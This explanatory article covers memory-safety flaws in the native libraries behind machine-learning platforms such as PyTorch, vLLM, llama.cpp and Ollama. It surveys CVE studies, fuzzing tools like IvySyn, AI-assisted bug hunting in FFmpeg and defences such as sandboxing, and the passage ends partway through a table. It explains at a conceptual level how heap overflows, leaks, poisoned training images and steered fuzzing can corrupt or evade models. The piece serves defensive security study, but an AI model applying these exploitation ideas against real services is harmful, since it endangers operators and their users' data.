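# Memory-safety flaws in the native libraries of machine-learning platforms, and how to sandbox those libraries

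## Native libraries inside a machine-learning platform

A machine-learning platform is software for training or running models. PyTorch and TensorFlow are general platforms, while vLLM is a server that runs large language models for many users at once. People program these platforms mostly in Python. Python is slow at arithmetic, and good C and C++ code already existed for opening photographs, unpacking archives and multiplying matrices, so the platforms load that code instead of reimplementing it. A *native library* is a collection of machine instructions, usually compiled from C or C++, that a program loads and calls. It is one kind of *dependency*, which is software by other authors that a program needs in order to run, either directly or because another dependency needs it.

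Native code is common in Python packages. In *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, Larson (2025) examined the 5,000 most-downloaded Python packages and found signs of C or C++ in 567 of them. Together, those 567 packages are downloaded about ten billion times a month. Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors, appeared in 95.

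C and C++ rely on the programmer to keep every read and write inside the right piece of memory. A *memory error* is a read or write of memory that the program should not access. In a machine-learning platform, a memory error in a native library is more serious than the library's modest job suggests, because the library often handles files from strangers and usually shares its memory with the model. Developers can rewrite the library in a safer language or put it in a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary that limits what the code inside can read, write or request from the operating system.

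### The path of one image

Suppose a user uploads a JPEG photograph to a service built on PyTorch. The service's Python code calls `decode_image()`, a function in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images. As PyTorch's *Decoding and Encoding images* explains, the function detects the file format, calls the matching decoder and turns the file straight into a tensor, the grid of numbers that a model takes as input. A *decoder* is code that turns a compressed file into pixels, sound samples or other raw data. (PyTorch has since deprecated this function in favour of a newer library, TorchCodec, but the older code is short enough to follow line by line.)

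Beneath the Python call lies a C++ function, which anyone can read in Debian's copy of *decode_jpeg.cpp*. It works as follows:

1. It gives libjpeg, a C library for JPEG files, the address and length of the uploaded bytes.
2. libjpeg reads the file's header, from which the function takes the width, the height and the number of colour channels.
3. The function allocates an empty tensor of height × width × channels bytes. For a colour photograph of 640 by 480 pixels that comes to 921,600 bytes.
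4. It passes libjpeg the address where the tensor's memory begins, and libjpeg writes one row of pixels there. The address moves forward by one row (1,920 bytes in this example), libjpeg writes the next row, and so on down to the last.
5. It rearranges the tensor so that the colour channels come first, and returns it to Python.

The service's Python code then scales the numbers and passes the tensor to the *learning engine*, the part of the platform that holds the model and computes training steps or predictions.

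The 921,600 bytes are a *buffer*, memory that a program reserves for a piece of data. The address in step 4 is a *pointer*, a number that identifies a location in memory. C and C++ do not check that a pointer stays within the buffer it came from. The rows fit because the loop stops at the same height used to size the tensor, and because libjpeg writes exactly one row at a time. If either condition failed, a write could run past the end of the buffer, and the processor would usually carry it out anyway.

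Other platforms reach native libraries through a Python package. The image loader in vLLM passes the uploaded bytes to Pillow, the most common Python package for images. Pillow in turn relies on outside libraries, and its *Building From Source* lists libjpeg, libtiff, OpenJPEG, libwebp and libavif among them. In either case, the Python programmer sees a line or two of code.

### One process, one address space

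An operating system runs each program as a *process*, with its own address space (the range of memory addresses it can use) and its own privileges, such as which files it may open and which network connections it may make. The system keeps processes out of one another's memory, but it does not isolate libraries within a process. When Python loads torchvision, libjpeg is loaded into the same process. Its code then runs with the Python program's privileges and can access any memory the program can, including the model, other users' inputs, and any passwords or access keys stored there. Decoding a JPEG requires almost none of this access, since libjpeg only has to read bytes and output pixels.

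An attacker who exploits a flaw in a single framework function can disrupt the whole host application, because nothing isolates the application from the function (Ahad, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *FreePart*, the paper that reports this, presents a system for splitting such applications into parts.

vLLM departs from this picture in part. In the layout that vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes, an API server process receives requests and loads images, an engine core process schedules the work, and one worker process for each graphics processor (GPU) loads the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes. A faulty image decoder there shares memory with the API server, and so with the requests of every user that the server is handling, but not with the weights. The overview gives throughput and the separation of concerns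 as reasons for the split; it does not mention security. And processes that one program starts normally run under the same user account, so a decoder in the API server can still open whatever files that account can.

### Three layers, and how large they are

libjpeg is one library among dozens. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, sorted the software of a deep-learning application into three layers. At the top are the application's own logic, the model and the data that training produced, which is what a developer normally sees. The framework sits in the middle: TensorFlow, say, with its tensors and ready-made neural-network layers. At the bottom are what they call building blocks, the packages that parse images and sound, do matrix arithmetic or store models on disk. In the example above, the service's Python code belongs to the top layer,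 PyTorch to the middle and libjpeg to the bottom. A flaw in either of the lower layers affects every application above it, including those whose developers have never heard of the library in question.

Xiao and colleagues also measured three frameworks of the day.

| Framework (2017) | Lines of code | Dependencies | What they counted as a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | 887,000 | 97 | Python modules that the code imports |
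| Caffe 1.0 | 127,000 | 137 | Compiled libraries that the program loads |
| Torch7 | 590,000 | 48 | Lua modules that the code requires |

The dependency figures cannot be used to rank the frameworks because they were not all counted the same way. The tool used for Caffe lists every compiled library the program loads, including libraries that other libraries need, while a count of import statements includes only the libraries named in the source code. This is partly why Caffe has the highest count, even though it has by far the least code of its own.

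All three versions are now outdated, and the layers have grown since. According to Debian's source listing, version 2.6.0 of PyTorch, the successor to Torch, has about 1.28 million lines of Python, 900,000 of C++ and 83,000 of C. Debian's *LICENSES_BUNDLED.txt* file for PyTorch has just over 80 entries for third-party components in the source tree, though some of these are testing or build tools that never run in a finished service.

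The number of packages in vLLM depends heavily on what one counts. Version 0.21.0, released on 15 May, has 69 direct dependencies, including Pillow, torchvision and the computer-vision library OpenCV, according to its package listing (vLLM, 2026). vLLM has since reached version 0.29.0, so the number has probably changed. *vllm-openai*, a ready-to-run image of the vLLM server from the security company Chainguard, contains 617 packages, including indirect dependencies and parts of the operating system such as the command shell.

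Even the larger number can leave out native code. Pillow is one of the 69 entries, but its installable package contains 16 compiled libraries that common dependency scanners don't detect, according to *PEP 770* (2025), a Python packaging standard that Larson also wrote. Some native libraries are also hard to do without. According to *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), many of vLLM's back ends for its central computation are wrappers around hand-optimised outside libraries, such as flash_attn and flashinfer, and cannot work without them.

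*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the 2017 method for TensorFlow. It examined the import statements of 52 open-source language-model projects. The projects imported 39 packages on average and 388 different packages in total, not counting Python's standard library. Most packages appeared in only one project, but PyTorch appeared in more than three quarters of them. A flaw in PyTorch, or in a library it depends on, could therefore affect most of these projects.

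### What a memory error is

The tensor in the JPEG example is stored on the *heap*, the region from which a program takes blocks of memory while it runs, often in sizes that can't be determined beforehand. A part of the program called the allocator finds a free block of the right size and returns a pointer to it. Unrelated blocks can end up next to each other.

An image two pixels by two, with three colour bytes per pixel, needs 6 bytes per row and a 12-byte buffer. Suppose the allocator places the buffer at address 1000, and the next block holds two of the model's weights, at four bytes each. (Real allocators usually leave gaps and bookkeeping data between blocks; the addresses here are simplified.) Suppose also that a faulty decoder sizes the buffer from the header, which gives a height of 2, but writes every row in the file, and the file contains three.

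| Addresses | Block | After two rows | After the third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1005 | Image buffer | Row 1 | Row 1 |
| 1006–1011 | Image buffer | Row 2 | Row 2 |
| 1012–1015 | Model data | Weight 0.25 | First four bytes of row 3 |
| 1016–1019 | Model data | Weight −1.50 | Last two bytes of row 3, then two bytes of the old weight |

This is a *heap overflow*, a write past the end of a block on the heap. If the third row is mid-grey, each of its bytes has the value 128. On an ordinary processor, the overflow then changes the weight 0.25 to a number too close to zero to matter, and −1.50 to about −1.504. The program reports no error, and the model runs with the altered weights. In a service that keeps its weights in the GPU's own memory, the block next to an image buffer is more likely to hold another user's input, a result or some internal record of the program. Python would have stopped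 with an error at the first byte past the end, because it checks every position in its own lists and arrays. Python and Rust are *memory-safe languages*, whose rules and checks prevent memory errors in ordinary code.

A related mistake is the *out-of-bounds read*, in which the program reads beyond the block instead of writing there, so it might output the contents of addresses 1012 to 1019 as pixels. Another, *use after free*, happens when a program gives a block back to the allocator but keeps the old pointer and uses it again. By then the allocator may have reused the block for other data, which the program will misread or overwrite.

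*Integer overflow* often leads to a heap overflow. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values only up to about 4.29 billion, and a larger result wraps round to a smaller number. For example, an image of 40,000 by 40,000 pixels in three colours needs 4.8 billion bytes, but a 32-bit calculation gives about 505 million. A program that allocates 505 million bytes and writes 4.8 billion will run far past the end of the buffer. torchvision's JPEG code avoids this by converting the width and height to 64-bit numbers before it allocates memory.

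Security researchers most fear *code execution*, in which an attacker makes the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing. This is possible because the heap holds pointers to functions that the program will call, as well as pixels and weights. An attacker who can overwrite one of these pointers can redirect the program. The attacker's instructions then run with all the privileges of the process.

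Operating systems make memory-safety flaws harder to exploit with *address randomisation* (ASLR), which places code and data at unpredictable addresses each time a program starts. An attacker must first learn these addresses, often from an out-of-bounds read or some other leak that reveals a pointer. A leak that looks harmless by itself can therefore help an attacker exploit a more serious flaw.

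Publicly known flaws of these kinds usually receive a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, such as CVE-2026-22778. CVE counts are a rough measure of how many flaws exist. Xiao and colleagues, for example, found several dozen flaws in the three frameworks and their dependencies, of which 15 had CVE numbers at publication.

### Attacks that need no memory error

Xiao and colleagues write that an attacker can reach a deep-learning application through its input files, its training data, or models that other people made. Native code reads all three, so a memory error can matter in each case. A program that takes pictures only from its built-in camera is at less risk than a public upload service, but Xiao and colleagues do not consider it safe, since an attacker might tamper with the sensor or imitate the camera's messages to a server. Some well-known attacks through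 the same three routes do not depend on faulty software, so better libraries would not prevent them.

*Adversarial examples* are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies them. They exploit weaknesses in what the model has learned, while the decoder works correctly and memory is not corrupted. Ahad and colleagues set these attacks aside as a separate problem, noting that a weakness in the model affects the model's decisions, while a flaw in the software can let an attacker do almost anything. Data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading samples in the training data, doesn't require a software flaw either, although one can help. Xiao and colleagues noticed that a framework and an ordinary image viewer sometimes parse the same file differently, so a person checking the training images may not see the image the model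 is trained on.

Unsafe model files are the case people most easily confuse with memory errors, because both can lead to code execution. Many programs have stored models as *pickles*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle can contain instructions to call functions, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. This is how the format works, so a loader with no memory errors would still run those calls. The defence is to block them, as vLLM does by loading saved tensors with a PyTorch setting that restricts the file to plain data.

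## Where memory errors have been found, and how they are found

Some researchers have surveyed the flaws in machine-learning software by reading a platform's CVE entries. Others search a project's history for changes that fixed a security flaw, whether or not anyone requested a CVE number for it. The second method finds far more flaws, many of which are not memory errors.

### Three surveys and their counts

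Before they designed FreePart, Ahad and colleagues studied 241 CVE entries from August 2018 to February 2022. They sorted the flaws by whether they affect loading, processing, displaying or storing data. All four tasks had flaws, but most were in functions that load or process data. Loading includes image decoding, and processing is mainly arithmetic on images and tensors.

In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues ran a keyword search on the commits (recorded changes to the source code) of seven libraries up to 1 September 2021. They checked the 5,609 matching commits by hand and kept 683. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined CVE entries with a keyword search of five projects up to January 2023 and identified 3,049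 vulnerabilities.

| Software | Ahad and colleagues (CVEs) | Shiri Harzevili and colleagues (repaired flaws) | Lai and colleagues (CVEs and repaired flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 172 | 250 | 2,154 |
| PyTorch | – | 75 | 217 |
| OpenCV | 22 | – | 563 |
| Pillow | 44 | – | – |
| NumPy | 3 | 149 | – |
| Others | – | 209 | 115 |
| Total | 241 | 683 | 3,049 |

TensorFlow is itself a platform, but the other 69 CVEs in the first column (29 per cent of the total) are in Pillow, OpenCV and NumPy, which platforms use as dependencies. None of the three surveys examined a library such as libjpeg or the video library FFmpeg in its own right, so these figures largely omit the lowest layer of the software.

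Of the 683 flaws that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues classified, 102, or 15 per cent, are memory errors in the narrow sense. These are the 96 buffer overflows and out-of-bounds reads in the class "Buffer", and six uses after free. The class called "Memory" is larger, with 226 flaws, or 33 per cent, but it includes 36 infinite loops and 133 memory leaks, in which a program forgets to give memory back. A leak can exhaust a machine, but it doesn't touch memory that belongs to something else. Adding the 51 null-pointer errors, in which a program follows a pointer that holds no valid address and usually crashes, raises the share of memory errors from 15 to 22 per cent. There were also 145 integer overflows, some of which can lead to a heap overflow.

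The most common root cause was errors involving data types (215 flaws, 31 per cent). Typically the code failed to check a tensor's shape, or stored a result in a number type too small to hold it. One TensorFlow fix replaced 32-bit integers with 64-bit ones, the same precaution that torchvision takes before it allocates memory for a JPEG. Memory-management mistakes were second, at 30 per cent.

Memory errors make up a much larger share of TensorFlow's CVE list than the 15 per cent above. Christou, Jin and colleagues report in *IvySyn* that TensorFlow received more than 280 CVE numbers for memory-safety problems in 2021 and 2022. Lai and colleagues counted about 373 CVEs of all kinds over the same period. The proportion is therefore around three quarters, though the two groups may have counted differently. Leaks and rounding mistakes probably seldom get a CVE number, which would explain much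 of the difference.

### What a CVE count measures

NumPy has three CVEs in one survey and 149 repaired flaws in another. Part of the gap arises because the three CVEs come from three and a half years, while the 149 repairs come from the project's whole history up to September 2021. The surveys also covered different kinds of flaws. More than half of the 149 were memory errors only in a loose sense, including 64 leaks, and just 19 were buffer errors or uses after free. Comparing the two totals therefore gives little indication of how many dangerous flaws never got a CVE number.

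Comparisons between projects are also unreliable. Lai and colleagues found ten times as many vulnerabilities in TensorFlow as in PyTorch, although TensorFlow had less than twice as much C and C++ code. But TensorFlow was the only one of their five projects to publish its own security advisories, and they tuned their search terms on those advisories. A search tuned that way will find more vulnerabilities in TensorFlow. All 36 CVEs in the sample of Shiri Harzevili and colleagues were also from TensorFlow, but this does not show that PyTorch had no memory errors that merited a CVE.

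Trends over time have the same problem. TensorFlow's cumulative CVE count rose from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by 10 January 2023. The increase was 209 in the first interval and 164 in the second, so the yearly number had already begun to fall, although Lai and colleagues call the growth exponential. Even a steady rise would not have proved that the code was getting worse, because researchers were building new tools to search TensorFlow during those years.

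A CVE count is therefore a lower bound on the number of flaws. CVEs show which kinds of flaw exist and which functions contain them, but a project without CVEs may be one that nobody has searched. The count also overstates the exposure of any one program. Ahad and colleagues examined 56 popular applications and found that the average application called only 1.4 vulnerable loading functions and 2.9 vulnerable processing functions. Most of the known flaws were in functions that the average application never used.

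### Coverage-guided fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means finding bugs by running a program on very many automatically altered inputs. In its simplest form the alterations are random, and most of the resulting files are so badly broken that a decoder rejects them at the first check. *Coverage-guided* fuzzing improves on this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. The tester compiles the program with extra instructions that note every branch the program takes.
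2. The tester supplies some valid files, called seeds.
3. The fuzzer picks a file, changes a few bytes and runs the program on the result.
4. If the altered file reached a branch that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the file away.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file for a developer to study.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 3, often for days or months.

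Step 4 helps the fuzzer get past checks that random bytes would rarely pass. Suppose a format begins with a signature of four fixed bytes. Four random bytes match it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. But if the decoder checks the bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can keep the first file that gets one byte right and then work on the next. Each byte takes about 256 attempts, or roughly 1,000 for all four, assuming the fuzzer is changing the right byte. The fuzzer can reach deeper parts of the decoder in the same way.

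Many memory errors don't cause a crash. In the earlier example, a third row of pixels overran its buffer and altered the weights without producing an error. Testers therefore usually add a *sanitiser*, such as AddressSanitizer, which surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program as soon as it touches one. Sanitisers slow programs down, so people use them for testing and not in a finished service.

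Decoders suit fuzzing very well because they take a single file as input and branch on almost every byte of it. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes how Google used the computing power of its data centres to fuzz FFmpeg, which led to on the order of a thousand fixes.

Fuzzing a model through its ordinary inputs works less well. A typical image classifier resizes every picture to the same shape and then performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order, so a photograph of a cat and a square of random noise take the same path through the code. After the first picture, changing the pixels reaches almost no new branches, so step 4 can't guide the fuzzer and its changes are guesses. Language models vary a little more, for instance with the length of the text. Mistakes in tensor code also tend to depend on a tensor's shape, its number type or an index,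 and an ordinary picture changes none of these once the service has resized it.

### IvySyn: fuzzing the arithmetic directly

Christou and colleagues built IvySyn to get around this. It tests the platform's *kernels* one by one and ignores the model. A kernel is a C or C++ function that performs one operation on tensors, such as multiplication. Developers normally call kernels indirectly, through a Python function that passes its arguments to the right kernel via a translation layer called the bindings.

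Earlier tools worked from the top of this stack. Some altered whole models, and mostly found wrong or inconsistent results. Others altered the arguments of Python functions, and did find memory errors, but Python functions don't declare what types they expect. A specialist had to write that information down by hand for each one. C++ functions do declare their types, so IvySyn starts at the bottom:

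1. It finds the kernels automatically. In TensorFlow they share a common structure that a program can recognise, and PyTorch lists its own in one file. IvySyn leaves out kernels that share data with other code, since repeated calls could interfere with one another.
2. It adds a fuzzing wrapper to each remaining kernel.
3. It runs the tests that the platform's own developers wrote. When a test reaches a kernel, the wrapper takes over and calls the kernel repeatedly with altered arguments. The test has already set up everything the kernel needs.
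4. The alterations respect the declared types. Where the kernel expects a tensor of 64-bit integers, it gets one, with unusual values or an unusual shape.
5. When a kernel crashes, IvySyn records the arguments.
6. It then works back up through the bindings to find a Python function that leads to that kernel, and writes a short Python program that causes the same crash.

The last step produces a Python program that crashes the platform, which developers can run to confirm that the flaw is reachable from Python. Without it, they would object that the Python layer might check its arguments and never pass the crashing tensor to the kernel. In one published example, the kernel computes the edit distance between two sequences, which is the number of single-item changes needed to turn one into the other. IvySyn found tensors that made this kernel write to an invalid address, then produced a Python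 call that triggers the error.

IvySyn helped the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, to which they assigned 39 CVE numbers. Besides memory errors, IvySyn looks for failed internal checks and arithmetic faults such as division by zero, which stop the program without corrupting memory. The flaws matter most where a service lets outsiders influence the arguments passed to these libraries, because someone who can already run arbitrary Python inside a platform has little need of a memory error. Christou and colleagues leave it to others to determine which services allow this, but they give IBM's Watson Discovery, which uses TensorFlow internally, as an example of the kind of application they have in mind.

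### What AI agents found in FFmpeg

FFmpeg has about 1.5 million lines of C and reads hundreds of media formats. After more than two decades of fuzzing and manual review, AI systems still found many flaws in it in 2026. Google's Big Sleep team disclosed 13 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found more with its Mythos model. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, by the security company depthfirst, describes how the company's own agent then found another 21 zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Several had been there for 15 to 20 years. The search cost about $1,000, a tenth of what Anthropic had spent.

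Unlike a fuzzer, the agent first reads the code to learn how the program is organised and where outside data can enter, which in FFmpeg is chiefly through the parsers for each format. It follows the data from those points through the code and forms hypotheses about what could go wrong. Several copies pursue different hypotheses in parallel. For each one, the agent checks whether an attacker controls the relevant values and whether the program can reach the suspect line. Finally, it constructs an input and runs FFmpeg on it. Language models can easily describe a plausible flaw that doesn't exist, so depthfirst counts a finding only if it can reproduce it. Eight of the 21 findings, including at least one heap overflow, had CVE numbers when the company published. Depthfirst also showed that some of the flaws could serve as a first step towards code execution.

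The two techniques can also work together. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026) documents a heap overflow that Claude Mythos Preview discovered in the decoder for the ON2AVC audio format. The file that triggers it came from a fuzzer. A six-line check fixes the flaw by rejecting any file that declares so many segments that the number of sound samples would overflow an integer. This is the same mistake as the image-size one in the previous section.

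People were also finding flaws in FFmpeg without any announced AI help. On 18 June 2026 JFrog, a software-security company, published CVE-2026-8461, a heap overflow in the decoder for MagicYUV video. JFrog's *FFmpeg is vulnerable to a Heap Out-of-Bounds Write in the MagicYUV Decoder* (2026) credits Ori Hollander of its research team and does not mention AI. The format stores each picture in slices, and can store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The decoder calculates how many rows of colour each slice needs, rounding up to a whole number. At certain slice heights it rounds up for every slice, and the extra rows accumulate until they no longer fit in the buffer. Common builds of FFmpeg include this decoder by default, though few users will have seen a MagicYUV file.

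The official entry, JFrog's *Heap out-of-bounds write via odd slice_height in FFmpeg MagicYUV decoder* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and warns that code execution is possible in some cases. Version 8.1.2 of FFmpeg fixes it. Red Hat, which sells ready-made AI servers, added its affected products to the entry, including its vLLM images for CPUs, Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Intel's Gaudi chips. vLLM's developers did not write the MagicYUV decoder, so reviewing their own code would not have revealed the error.

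### llama.cpp, a platform with flaws of its own

llama.cpp is an open-source engine, written in C and C++, that runs language models on a user's own computer or server. Here the flaws lie in the platform itself. In August 2026 Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reported that researchers at the security conference of that name had revealed ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including critical memory-safety flaws.

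Another flaw followed in November, in an optional llama.cpp server component that spreads a model's work across several machines. The machines send one another tensors and instructions to copy them. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its bounds check when the destination of a copy was a tensor with no elements, so the copy wrote to memory it should not have touched. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an attacker needs no password and can also ask the server where its buffers begin, which reveals some of the addresses that address randomisation is meant to hide. The flaw scores 9.3 out of 10 on the current severity scale. The project released a corrected build on 24 November, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw.

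Sandboxing the image decoder would not protect against this flaw, because the faulty code handles the model's own tensors. Only users who turn on the optional server are exposed, but they may not know they are running llama.cpp, since Faisal notes that it powers many self-hosted chatbots and coding assistants. Those products depend on llama.cpp just as vLLM depends on FFmpeg, so whether a flaw counts as a platform's own or as a library's depends on which product is being considered.

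### More reports than maintainers can handle

Finding flaws now takes little effort, but repairing them still takes people. The best figures come from Anthropic, which reports flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals. These totals cover all kinds of flaws and software, but the memory errors already made public include several in the image libraries ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR.

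| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled in five months, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked most of the 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Checking is slow because a person has to reproduce each flaw, and in May Anthropic had already named human capacity to sort, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck. Much of the delay can come before a flaw is reported to the software's developers. Anthropic logged the ON2AVC overflow on 26 March, but a security firm didn't send it to FFmpeg until 28 May, nine weeks later. FFmpeg released a patch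 twelve days after that.

These numbers are also a reason to rely less on CVE counts. Anthropic's programme had produced only 230 CVE records by November, partly because many projects publish an advisory on GitHub instead, or fix flaws without announcing them. Some reports are also redundant. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic's total of reported flaws was lower in November than in October because many turned out to be duplicates of its own findings. VulnCheck noticed that several patches predated Anthropic's reports. Another group, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

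How well a project copes with vulnerability reports depends heavily on its staff. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) compares Mozilla with radare2, a program for analysing compiled code that pancake maintains largely alone and as a hobby. Mozilla shipped 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of Firefox, after more than 100 developers had worked for about two months. Pancake asked Anthropic to scan radare2 and received 372 reports in one night. He found no false positives among them, although he had spent years fuzzing the code and had already fixed what an OpenAI tool had found. His project's policy is to fix and disclose every known vulnerability within 24 hours.

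Zeek, a network-monitoring program, falls between the two. Its team already had continuous fuzzing, sanitisers and compulsory code review when it began scanning the code with OpenAI's models in the spring. Within a few months it had published 74 security advisories, according to *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026). Neither radare2 nor Zeek is machine-learning software, but like FFmpeg, both are large, well-tested programs that parse untrusted data.

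Projects and distributors have found several ways to keep up. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. Ubuntu groups repairs, and one of its notices, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, covers a series of FFmpeg flaws in audio, video and streaming formats. Other reports go unanswered. In August 2026 a further flaw in llama.cpp's server component, which an earlier repair of a related problem had left open, became public as CVE-2026-78147. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) records that someone had reported the flaw on the project's GitHub page, where the report closed automatically for inactivity. The US National Vulnerability Database normally adds its own analysis to such entries, but it marked this one "Deferred".

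## What a memory error in a library can do to a model

A memory error often crashes the program, but an attacker may instead want to obtain another user's data, cause a wrong prediction, corrupt the model or take control of the machine. Xiao and colleagues (2017) examined what an attacker could do with the flaws they had found. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, looked for bugs that change a machine-learning program's output without stopping it.

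Code execution is the strongest outcome, because an attacker who controls the process can cause all the others. Stevens and colleagues point out that attackers may still prefer a weaker outcome if nobody will notice it.

### Which components an attacker can reach

Stevens and colleagues divide a typical machine-learning program into six components and list the mistakes that would matter in each. In the table, *evasion* means making the model misclassify a particular input, *poisoning* means corrupting what the model learns, and *misclustering* means putting a sample in the wrong group. *Overflow* means numeric overflow, not heap overflow. A *NaN* ("not a number") is the result of an undefined calculation, such as the logarithm of a negative number.

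| Component | Its job | Mistakes | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Turns a file into numbers | Missing checks on the input | Poisoning, evasion, misclustering, crash, code execution |
| Prediction | Applies the model | Overflow, underflow, NaN, lost precision | Poisoning, evasion |
| Cost function | Measures the model's error during training | Overflow, underflow, NaN, lost precision | Poisoning, crash or hang |
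| Minimisation algorithm | Adjusts the model to reduce that error | Overflow, underflow, NaN, lost precision | Poisoning, crash or hang |
| Model representation | Stores the model | Lost precision | Poisoning, evasion |
| Clustering | Groups similar samples | Overflow, underflow, NaN, lost precision | Misclustering |

Most of these are arithmetic faults, which can do damage without any memory error. For instance, if the cost function keeps returning NaN, the minimisation algorithm may run for ever without improving the model. Memory errors are mainly in the first row, with the image decoders and archive readers.

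Stevens and colleagues argue that every outside attack has to start with feature extraction, because no other component takes in outside data. That fits a program that reads image files better than a modern language-model server. vLLM, for example, lets users send *prompt embeddings*, tensors that take the place of written text. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a flaw in how vLLM loaded them could corrupt memory, partly because PyTorch 2.8.0 had switched off a check on such tensors by default.

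### Crashes and hangs

An attacker often needs to control only one input file to crash a service. Xiao and colleagues list 12 of their 15 CVEs as crashes or other forms of denial of service, two as heap overflows and one as an integer overflow. Eleven of the 15 are in OpenCV. These labels can understate a flaw. They list CVE-2017-12601 as a crash, but Mariš (2017), in *Bug 1483896 (CVE-2017-12601)*, describes it for Red Hat as a buffer overflow in OpenCV's BMP decoder.

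A library bug can hang a program without a memory error. NumPy's `pad()` function contained a loop that never ended if the caller passed it an empty vector. Xiao and colleagues used a specially made sound file to trigger this bug and hang a sample TensorFlow program that classifies city sounds.

Operators will notice that a service has stopped, but they may not know which file stopped it. Stevens and colleagues collected 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, and suggested opening every image in Pillow first and discarding any that Pillow rejects. Seven of the 3,197 got past this filter (0.22 per cent, misprinted in the paper as 0.0022 per cent). But Pillow also relies on C libraries, so the filter exposes a second set of decoders to the same untrusted files.

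A check inside the decoder avoids that problem. The patch that followed Xiao and colleagues' report makes OpenCV test an image's dimensions before decoding it. If they are too large, OpenCV raises an exception, an error that the calling program can catch and survive. Someone later reported this exception as a denial-of-service flaw, but GitHub's *GHSA-vh8h-jg54-v92w* (2022) marks the report as disputed.

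### Leaked memory

An attacker who exploits an out-of-bounds read also needs a way to receive the data that was read. In 2026, a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, provided both the read and a way to receive the data. Ollama can convert model files that users upload. If a file declared a tensor larger than the data it contained, Ollama read past the end of the buffer and put the neighbouring memory into the converted model.

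That memory could include users' prompts, conversation histories and access keys, according to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from Cyera, which found the flaw. About 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, and Ollama requires no password by default. Cyera rated the severity 9.1 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives 8.8 on the newer version of the scale.

A read of this kind changes nothing and doesn't necessarily crash the program, so an operator may never notice it. Cyera therefore advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to assume that its secrets may have leaked, and to replace them.

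Ollama's developers wrote the faulty code in Go, a memory-safe language, rather than in C. But they used Go's `unsafe` package, which lets programmers bypass the language's protections, as The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) explains. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

### Steered fuzzing and the missing face

An ordinary fuzzer can't tell when a model gives a wrong answer, because a wrong answer doesn't crash the program. Stevens and colleagues solved this with *steered fuzzing*, which turns the wrong answer into a crash. For OpenCV's face detector it works as follows:

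1. The tester chooses a photograph in which the program finds a face.
2. The tester adds code that catches any crash in the image parser and makes the program exit normally. The fuzzer then ignores such crashes.
3. After the detection step, the tester adds a line that deliberately crashes the program if it has found no face.
4. The tester runs American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a coverage-guided fuzzer, with the photograph as its seed.

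Each crashing file that AFL saves is a picture in which the program no longer finds a face. A person still has to check that the face is there, because the fuzzer might have destroyed it. The tester also has to choose which of the program's decisions to watch, which is why Stevens and colleagues call the method semi-automated.

After 10.1 million alterations, AFL produced a valid JPEG that showed a face in Google Photos, but OpenCV's detector found no face in it. OpenCV had rendered the file incorrectly, so the detector received a damaged picture. The method succeeded in all five trials.

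An attacker would need to control only the picture, and anyone who opened it in an ordinary viewer would see nothing wrong. Unlike an adversarial example, the attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Stevens and colleagues stress that it works at the first attempt. The finished picture does, but finding it required running a copy of the detector millions of times, which is easy with open-source software and harder with a private system.

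This is the clearest changed prediction in the study, but it came from a rendering fault and not from a memory error. Only four of the seven bugs that Stevens and colleagues found were memory errors:

| Software | Bug | CVE number | Memory error | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Same block of memory freed twice | CVE-2016-1516 | Yes | Code execution |
| OpenCV | Heap corruption | CVE-2016-1517 | Yes | Crash |
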